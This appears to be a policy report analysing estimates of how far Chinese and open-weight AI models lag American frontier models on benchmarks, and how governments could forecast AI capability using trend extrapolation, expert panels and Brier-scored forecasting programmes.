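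Finally, CAISI converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. One unit of θ is therefore worth 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. In May, NIST described the scale as a threefold increase in the odds for every 200 points, which is rounded down from the square root of ten, about 3.16.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through

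The scores and their 95 percent confidence intervals below are CAISI's, and the last two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Model | Score | Odds relative to DeepSeek V4 | Success on a task DeepSeek V4 solves half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | 14 times | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | 0.75 times | 43% |

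GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, which is a 14/15, or 93 percent, chance of success.

The same 460-point gap produces different gaps in success rates on other tasks. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 succeeds 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time, a difference of 51 percentage points. The difference shrinks to nine percentage points on tasks where DeepSeek V4 succeeds 90 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 should reach 99 percent.

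If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on the gap is the square root of 28² + 28², or about 40 points. The gap then lies between 420 and 500 points, and GPT-5.5's odds are 11 to 18 times as high. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini are 51 points apart, which is within their combined margin of 54, so CAISI's results do not clearly separate them.

### From points to months

CAISI converts a model's score into a lag by finding the date when American models reached the same level. It found that DeepSeek V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight line through the scores of each country's record-setting models over time. The horizontal distance between the two lines shows how far the United States tends to lead, which was also roughly eight months.

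DeepSeek's own benchmark results put DeepSeek V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But on CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4, far more than the margins of error can explain.

Sampling error matters little here compared with the choice of tests. Replacing DeepSeek's tests with CAISI's changed the lag by six months, while a rough calculation suggests that a sampling error of 28 points would change it by less than a month. The calculation assumes that CAISI's tests and formula are sound, that GPT-5's true score was 800, and that the American frontier rose in a straight line to GPT-5.5's 1260 over the next eight months. The frontier then rose by 57.5 points a month, so 28 points is worth about half a month. The straight line is the weakest assumption, because Opus 4.6 scored only 999 six months after GPT-5. That suggests an early rise of about 33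 points a month, and at that rate 28 points would be worth nearly a month.

Three of CAISI's nine benchmarks account for nearly all of that difference. DeepSeek V4 scored well below Opus 4.6 on the hacking puzzles (32 percent vs. 46 percent), ARC-AGI-2 (46 vs. 63), and PortBench, CAISI's private software test (44 vs. 60). On the other six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 averages 87.8 percent and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2. An official with only those six would have thought the two models were equally capable and estimated the lag at two or three months, about what DeepSeek's own results implied.

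The eight-month figure therefore depends on whether those three tests measure ability better than the other six. They probably do, because models already score near the maximum on the three mathematics contests, and SWE-bench Verified contains broken tasks and leaked answers. Developers also have less chance to train on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2's restricted tasks, although the hacking puzzles are public. Still, three tests are a narrow basis for a claim about overall capability.

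### GLM-5.2 and a changed suite

In July, CAISI applied the same formula to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and reported that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which is about six months older. A separate fit for cyber skills put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which is just over four months older.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This is the second case in which CAISI's tests implied a much longer lag than the roughly two months implied by the developer's chosen tests.

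The individual scores don't support the conclusion that Chinese developers narrowed the gap from eight months to six in under two months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 have eight benchmarks in common, and their margins of error overlap on seven of them. If GLM-5.2 were no better than DeepSeek V4, and so level with GPT-5, its lag would have been about ten months, because it came out later than DeepSeek V4. GLM-5.2 did score higher on the hacking puzzles, 39 percent to 32, but that gain probably amounts to only about a month of progress.

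The change in tests may explain much of the rest. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, the test of attacks on the Chrome browser. The July suite covers four subjects instead of five, and the overall fit uses 15 benchmarks instead of 16. The word "similar" is also imprecise, since models several months apart can have close scores. CAISI could settle the question by reporting DeepSeek V4's lag on the July suite.

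### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Its statistical method resembles item response theory (IRT) but uses scores for whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

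The four-month average lag depends partly on a lenient rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it resampled its benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

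Epoch AI also counts from a different date, though both methods are valid. CAISI counts from when American developers first reached a model's level, while Epoch AI counts from when that level was last the best available. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, just above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Counting from GPT-5's release, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4, gives a lag of eight months. Epoch AI's method gives only five months if no other model passed Kimi K2.6's score before Gemini 3 Pro did, because that score would have matched the frontier until mid-November.

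The two estimates also cover different sets of models. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI's index had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro when it published its estimate. Epoch AI acknowledges that its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their most capable closed models.

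*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, measures how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks. They took roughly eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six on public ones. The most likely explanation is contamination, or that developers of open-weight models train more heavily for public tests.

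That finding explains much of the disagreement between CAISI and Epoch AI, but its evidence has weaknesses. Some of the "private" benchmarks were only partly private, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the decisions about which data points to include. Testers who want to protect their questions also often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoids this problem by running the models on its own cloud servers.

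The choice of tests can change the estimated lag, even with the same model and the same way of counting. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an analysis posted on GitHub by yaroslavvb (2026), uses the Artificial Analysis index and also counts back to the earliest release at the same level. It matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months, whereas CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. The two results conflict, so an official would have to decide which set of tests to trust.

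The British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber skills. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each model matched the same counterpart when the institute used 96 tasks and gave the models twenty times as much text to work with.

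The upper figure comes from longer simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. The headline range therefore describes the best open-weight model, not DeepSeek V4. UK AISI considers these attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it couldn't keep following a long plan.

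| Estimate | Comparison | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier American models | Four subjects | About 6 months overall, just over 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed models | About 40 benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models | Cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
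| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |

Most of these figures can be true together. CAISI and UK AISI agree closely where they overlap, since each matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills with those of Opus 4.6 on its own tests. CAISI's estimate is the most relevant to a decision about chip exports, because it compares countries and covers several subjects. A bank that wants to know how long it has before criminals can download a model with today's hacking abilities should start with UK AISI's estimate.

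These figures can go out of date within months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

### What one number hides

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models at Interconnects, argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) against measuring the gap with one number, because it doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched. CAISI's own results support him. The 1PL formula assumes that GPT-5.5's odds of success are 14 times DeepSeek V4's on every task, and the benchmark scores allow a rough check of that.

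A whole benchmark will show a smaller odds ratio than 14, because it mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose DeepSeek V4 solves half the tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. GPT-5.5 should then average about 80 percent, and the odds ratio between those averages is only 4. The ratios on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are between 4 and 5.5, which is consistent with the formula. But the ratio is 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 on FrontierScience, OpenAI's science benchmark. GPT-5.5's lead is therefore probably much smaller in some kinds of work than in others, unless those two benchmarks don't distinguish well between good models.

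A two-parameter version of IRT would help with the second possibility by letting tasks differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. CAISI preferred the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicted results well. Caution about adding parameters is reasonable because CAISI has only 35 models from which to estimate each task's difficulty, while an exam board may have thousands of students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026) questions more broadly whether AI benchmark data suit the method at all.

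Publishing separate scores for each subject is the best reply to Lambert's objection, and CAISI did this for cyber skills in July. But even a score for one subject can leave out important differences in ability. In the joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but NIST reports that it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3's combined cyber score also has a wider margin of error than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

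A capability score leaves out price as well. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. The price gap with the larger American models is much wider. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus, so a much less capable model could still be more useful for some crimes.

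### Judgements behind the score

Lambert's colleague Florian Brand has made the most detailed criticism of CAISI's DeepSeek result. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large gap to the same three benchmarks. They point out that CAISI ran only part of the hacking-puzzle test on DeepSeek V4, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public ranking. They say the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index has stayed between about three and seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

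The complaint about ARC-AGI-2 is the weakest of the three. CAISI scored every model the same way on that test, so its figures allow a fair comparison between the models even if they don't match the public ranking.

CAISI *imputed* DeepSeek V4's 32 percent on the hacking test, meaning it used the model's results on some of the puzzles to estimate its score on all of them. IRT is well suited to this, because other models' results show how hard the missing puzzles are. But the estimate could be wrong if the puzzles CAISI ran differed from the rest in some way other than difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab advises taking account of why results are missing when imputing them, but CAISI does not give the reason in either report.

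Even a large error in the imputed score would not remove most of the lag. In CAISI's May results, one percentage point in the five-subject average corresponds to about 25 points on the Elo scale. If DeepSeek V4's true hacking score were 46 percent, the same as Opus 4.6's, its average would rise by nearly three percentage points and its Elo score by about 70. That would shorten the lag by one to two months, depending on how fast the frontier was rising. This calculation is rough, but CAISI could easily do it properly and publish the result.

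Brand also thinks that CAISI's simple scaffold and fixed budget understate what the models can do. He would test each model in the software its developer trained it to use, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A common scaffold makes the comparison more even but may not show any model at its best. Nobody knows whether better scaffolds would widen or narrow the gap between open and closed models, though Brand believes the gap is smaller in practice than Lambert does. An agency could test a few models both ways and report how much the lag changes.

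CAISI committed to its test suite in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek V4 did badly. That suspicion is serious because three tests matter so much. But the commitment does not show that the tests cover the right subjects, that the imputed score is accurate or that the scaffold is fair. It also does not make results comparable after the suite changes.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. Even equal weights, which look neutral, make contest mathematics, where the models are nearly tied, as important as cyber skills, where they are far apart. Someone who cared only about military uses would probably give cyber skills more weight, and someone interested in office work might drop the hacking puzzles. No statistical method can choose between these priorities. The agency should publish the lag under several sets of weights so that officials can see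 whether their decision depends on the choice. If the lag stays between seven and nine months, the weights hardly matter, but if it ranges from two to ten, officials have good reason not to rely on one figure.

The evidence so far does not suggest that CAISI chose subjects in which it expected Chinese models to do badly, though its place in the Commerce Department might have given it a reason to. The WeirdML team found a similar lag on private benchmarks, and CAISI reported some results favourable to Chinese developers, including DeepSeek V4's low cost.

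It also isn't clear which answer the department would want, since a short lag would help the case for tightening its export controls. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that closing loopholes in the controls could extend the American lead to years. Another, Michael Horowitz, thinks that whether DeepSeek has closed the gap is the wrong question.

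Outsiders can download DeepSeek V4 and repeat CAISI's public tests, but they can't run PortBench, and they would need the ARC Prize Foundation's help to run the restricted ARC-AGI-2 tasks. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are two of the three tests that produce the estimated eight-month lag.

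## Forecasting AI capability for government

### Why a current score is not enough

A capability score describes a model that already exists, but most government decisions take effect a year or more after officials start work on them. Suppose a parliament bases a law on what AI can do today, and the law takes two years to come into force. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every eight months, models will be able to complete tasks eight times as long when the law takes effect.

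*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, says that budget rules routinely delay the Pentagon's software purchases for months, which can be long enough to make an AI purchase obsolete. The brief also argues that a small office tracking the growth in computing power could have predicted by 2022 that America would be short of electricity for AI. That is plausible, but the brief looks back only at trends that continued, and an office working in 2022 would also have had to guess which trends would stop.

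A forecast that officials can act on has four parts:

- a dated question, such as "Will any open-weight model complete UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts by 31 December 2027?";
- a resolution rule, which fixes how to decide the answer;
- a probability;
- a decision that depends on the probability.

The resolution rule in this example would have to specify who runs the test, how much text the model may process, and which version of the model counts. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), models get up to 100 million tokens in these simulations and would probably do better with more. The version matters because a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

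Forecasts are less precise when they express probabilities in words instead of numbers. For *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) asked 25 policy experts and former analysts what "moderately likely" meant, and most answers fell between 50 and 75 percent. American intelligence standards define "likely" by an equally wide range, 55 to 80 percent. One official asked for percentages rounded to the nearest five, to avoid overstating their precision.

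Governments most often leave out the decision that a measurement or forecast is meant to inform. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found in September 2026 that the public record did not yet show how agencies use CAISI's evaluations in procurement or anything else. Forecasts could easily end up with no clear link to decisions either.

### Extrapolating a trend

The simplest forecast assumes that recent growth will continue. For a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals, the formula is

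H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the time horizon today, d is the doubling time in months, and H(t) is the time horizon t months from now. Turned round, t = d × log2(H/H0) gives the number of months until the time horizon reaches a chosen length H.

UK AISI fits this kind of curve to its cyber tests, using each model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. The institute determined task length by timing human experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which understates what they can do but keeps the results comparable over time. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

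In November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two doubling times soon lead to very different forecasts:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 16 minutes becomes, after a year | Time to grow from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
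|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025) | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | 39 months |
| 4.7 months (February 2026) | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | 23 months |

The institute then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend implied. The institute could not measure how much better, because only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. It also could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

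The AI Security Institute had already checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This is a good check of the past trend, but it cannot show whether the pace is about to change. An official who took 4.1 to 5.0 months as the full range of possibilities would have been surprised by the next two models. Officials should take literally the institute's warning that its curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", because the curve is based on so few models.

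An agency can still get a usable probability from the formula by weighting several doubling times. Suppose it assigns a 30 percent chance to eight months, 50 percent to 4.7 months and 20 percent to three months. Starting from 16 minutes, the time horizon after a year would be 45 minutes, 94 minutes or just over four hours. The chance that it passes one hour is therefore 70 percent. The weights are a matter of judgement, but outsiders can see and dispute them.

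Other data give some support to the faster trend. UK AISI used METR's results on software tasks, excluding Mythos Preview, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. But the two organisations tested many of the same companies' models, so a new training method could surprise them both at once.

Another option is to extrapolate a combined capability scale instead of one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to forecast a rise of 1.8 units over three years, twice the improvement between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The paper calls this forecast naive and notes that every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the trend already depends on one change of method.

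The data behind all such curves are weaker than they look. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence. Few records connected a model's capability to the resources behind it, some benchmarks changed scale between versions, and many observations came from a small number of sources. Ten scores from one tester may share the same error, which would make a fitted line look more certain than it is.

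### Asking people

People can account for things a formula ignores, such as a pause in training or a shortage of chips. Governments can ask subject experts or *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters' accuracy on geopolitical questions persisted for several years, so it was not just luck.

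The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The evaluator averages this over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose three out of four events happen. A forecaster who gave each of the four a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 on each of the three that happened and 0.81 on the one that didn't, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who said 70 percent each time scores 0.09 and 0.49, for an average of 0.19. The second forecaster has the better, lower score because a confident mistake adds so much to the average.

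The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q.

Combining many people's forecasts is usually more accurate than relying on one person's, because some of their errors cancel out. The simplest method is to take the average or the median. The Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team, also gave more weight to people with good forecasting records and sometimes moved the combined forecast away from 50 percent, for example from 70 to 90 percent. The argument for moving it is that each person knows only part of the evidence, so the group as a whole should be more confident than its average member.

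Adjusting a forecast from 70 to 90 percent improves its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.01 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.49 to 0.81 if it doesn't. The adjustment therefore improves the average score only if events of this kind happen more than 80 percent of the time. An agency should test it on past questions before using it on AI.

### How forecasts of AI have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other long-term risks. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

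Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9, 7 and 20 percent to scores that models went on to reach on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, while experts gave 21, 25 and 44 percent. Treated as three yes-or-no questions, these forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.77 for the superforecasters and 0.50 for the experts, so both groups would have done better by answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are very few, and all of them depended on the same surge in language models, but a ministry still should not assume that people who forecast elections and wars well will also forecast AI well.

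The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys that began in June 2025. Each month it questions AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians from the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026:

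| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which a model reaches 8 hours at 80% | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year in which most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not given |

The panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80 percent.

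The forecast for the end of 2026 looked too low almost immediately. When the survey opened, the record 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days the record had passed the public's forecast and covered 84 percent of the growth that the median expert expected by the end of December. The May result alone does not prove the experts wrong, because their median was still 18 minutes higher and the question stays open until the end of the year.

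The experts' forecast is slower than a plain trend. It implies a doubling time of about seven months, whereas UK AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's data. With 4.2 months, the formula gives about six hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in early 2027, roughly three years before the experts' median. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but whenever an agency's panel departs from the trend, the agency should explain why. Progress could also be faster than the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts believe AI's contribution to developing better AI will lead to an explosion of capabilities.

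Repeating a question shows whether people change their minds. LEAP asked people twice, nine months apart, to predict AI's impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact like that of electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Poor wording can spoil even a well-run survey. LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of that year, that each one was closest to what had happened. The answers are forecasts of the panel's future opinion, not probabilities of the scenarios themselves. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a critic explained the error. *A major flaw* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,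 also objected that even the slowest scenario came close to AGI, which left no good answer for anyone who expected slower progress.

### What governments have tried

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find out which methods worked. Five teams recruited thousands of volunteers, who answered about 100 questions a year on political, economic and social events. Every day the teams sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, which compared them with the simple average of a control group's forecasts.

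The Good Judgment Project easily beat the other four teams. A government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, reports that the project improved on the control group by about 70 percent and that a one-hour online course made individuals about 10 percent more accurate. The other teams struggled to keep enough volunteers because forecasting took about an hour a week.

The tournament did not prove that amateurs forecast better than intelligence analysts, though people often cite it as proof. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, which Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, corrects that claim. On 139 questions in 2013 and 2014, the project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than an internal prediction market where intelligence staff traded on the outcomes. But the project's volunteers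 gave their probabilities in surveys, so the difference could come from the method as much as from the people, and nobody compared individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

The results changed intelligence work very little. Analysts were reluctant to give numbers that others could score. Ciocca and colleagues add that some programmes advanced the science without a clear user in mind, and that others never moved from research funding to a permanent budget. IARPA's separate project on forecasting science and technology, the one closest to AI, lasted only from 2013 to 2015. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, says attempts to bring probabilities into American intelligence analysis have "fallen flat", largely because of internal politics.

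Britain instead made officials the forecasters. Its platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020 under the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office responsible for standards of analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting questions such as whether China will invade Taiwan by a given date. They forecast anonymously, so a junior official can disagree with a senior one, and the site ranks them by accuracy.

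After a year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on Cosmic Bazaar. Ciocca and colleagues present it as a model for the United States, mainly because so many people used it. They don't give accuracy figures or name any decision that it changed. The participation was still an achievement, given how many American programmes had failed to win over the officials they were meant for.

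The third precedent, INFER, dealt with AI directly. It opened in 2022 at the University of Maryland as the successor to a Georgetown University platform, and took questions from US officials. Its staff held workshops to break large issues into questions that people could forecast. The questions on American competitiveness in AI covered academic research, human capital and innovation. In 2023 INFER also shared questions on AI with Cosmic Bazaar, according to its *Looking back* (2023).

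RAND took the platform over in 2024 and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. That year it asked forecasters whether China could make advanced lithography tools, the machines that print patterns on chips, so that researchers studying export controls could compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts. The initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) reports that a group of 50 selected forecasters consistently did better than the crowd. It also expresses the hope that the lithography forecasts "will help inform proposed policy actions".

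RAND has since closed the initiative. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 questions, 298 of them scored. Officials clearly commissioned some of this work, but the published accounts do not identify a decision that depended on it.

The three programmes suggest that governments can produce good forecasts more easily than they can get anyone to use them. In 2022 the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave, on average, a 74 percent chance that the US government would adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. That period has years left, but the closure of the RAND platform makes adoption less likely.

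### A standing programme

A public agency that already tests models could run a better forecasting programme than any of these, because it can write questions about its own tests and resolve them itself. CAISI could ask how many months the best Chinese model will trail the American frontier on its July 2027 test suite. UK AISI could ask what the cyber time horizon will be at 2.5 million tokens. Forecasters would need past scores and sample tasks, but not the secret test questions. To avoid suspicion, staff who make forecasts should not decide how the questions resolve.

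The question bank should include both short-term and long-term questions. Questions that resolve within three months show fairly soon which forecasters are accurate, while those that run for one to three years match the time it takes to pass laws and complete purchases. Each question needs a named official who has agreed in advance what the answer might change, and the agency probably doesn't need any question for which it cannot find one.

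Forecast updates should appear on fixed dates, as inflation figures do, so that no minister can delay an unfavorable one. The America First Policy Institute wants CAISI to send senior national security officials a quarterly report on AI competition, with a classified annex. Quarterly updates are sensible for the full set of forecasts, but a model like Mythos Preview can make a forecast obsolete in a day. The RAND Forecasting Initiative addressed this by sending monthly summaries and also alerts, usually once or twice a month, when its crowd's forecast moved notably.

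Alert levels connect a probability to an action. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability is higher than C/L. Suppose that it costs £2 million to prepare advice for banks on a new kind of attack, and that the advice would prevent £20 million of losses. The agency should then prepare it once the chance of the attack passes 10 percent. For the earlier question about open-weight models, the levels might be:

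| Alert level | Probability | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Under 10% | Update the forecast each quarter |
| Prepare | 10 to 40% | Draft advice for banks and hospitals, and test it with a few of them |
| Act | Over 40% | Issue the advice and pay for urgent repairs to government systems |

Officials will argue about the losses, which are hard to estimate, and it is better that they do so before the alert than during it.

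A public track record lets people judge whether to trust the forecasts. The agency should publish every forecast, including the bad ones, next to the trend formula's forecast from the same day. If the panel's Brier score is 0.19 and the formula's is 0.25, the panel's score is 24 percent better and the panel is worth its cost. If the formula scores better, the agency can save money by dropping the panel.

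Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of 20 independent events a 70 percent chance should expect 14 of them to happen, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. With five questions a year, the agency would learn very little for a long time, particularly because forecasts about AI tend to be right or wrong together.

AI models could cheaply update forecasts on hundreds of questions. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the best AI bots on 99 questions, and the professionals still did better (*FutureEval Spring Results*, 2026). Bots could provide a second baseline, though an agency would have to be careful about using a company's model to forecast that company's progress.

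Ciocca and colleagues found that officials would trust a forecast more if it came with the forecasters' reasons and a description of who took part. Most officials also thought that an analyst who disagrees with the crowd should explain why. These findings fit the advice in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) to use forecasting to supplement established methods of analysis rather than replace them.

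### Where forecasts can go wrong

A forecasting question can lose its value if its benchmark is saturated or revised before the question resolves. FrontierMath's hardest tier was saturated about 14 months after its launch, so a two-year question about it would have given officials no information in its second year. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the answer to whether GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon exceeded three hours would have changed from no to yes, even though the model had not changed.

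An agency can limit this problem if it owns the test. It can promise to keep running the old edition until the question closes, or publish a conversion between the editions. It can also ask questions that do not depend on one benchmark, such as whether novices with a model's help can write a feasible virology protocol in a controlled trial. Trials are slow and expensive, so most questions will still have to use benchmarks, and the agency will have to cancel some of them. It should set the rules for cancellation in advance, because otherwise it will be tempted to cancel the questions it got wrong.

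A more serious objection is that a correct forecast of a benchmark may be a poor guide to real-world effects. UK AISI does not claim to know how its cyber results carry over to defended, real-world systems. Economic effects are no easier to infer from benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that structural and predictive tests give conflicting results on whether economic benchmarks for AI are valid.

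LEAP has started to ask about harm directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. Many questions asked people to assume a particular pace of AI progress, which separates uncertainty about the pace from uncertainty about the harm that would follow. If rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, and the risk of a certain harm is 30 percent with rapid progress and 5 percent without it, the total risk is 10 percent (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05). If the agency's tests then show rapid progress, officials can use the 30 percent figure. But nobody can score a forecast for 2050 in time to help today's ministers, so the agency would also need questions about smaller harms that occur every year, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud.

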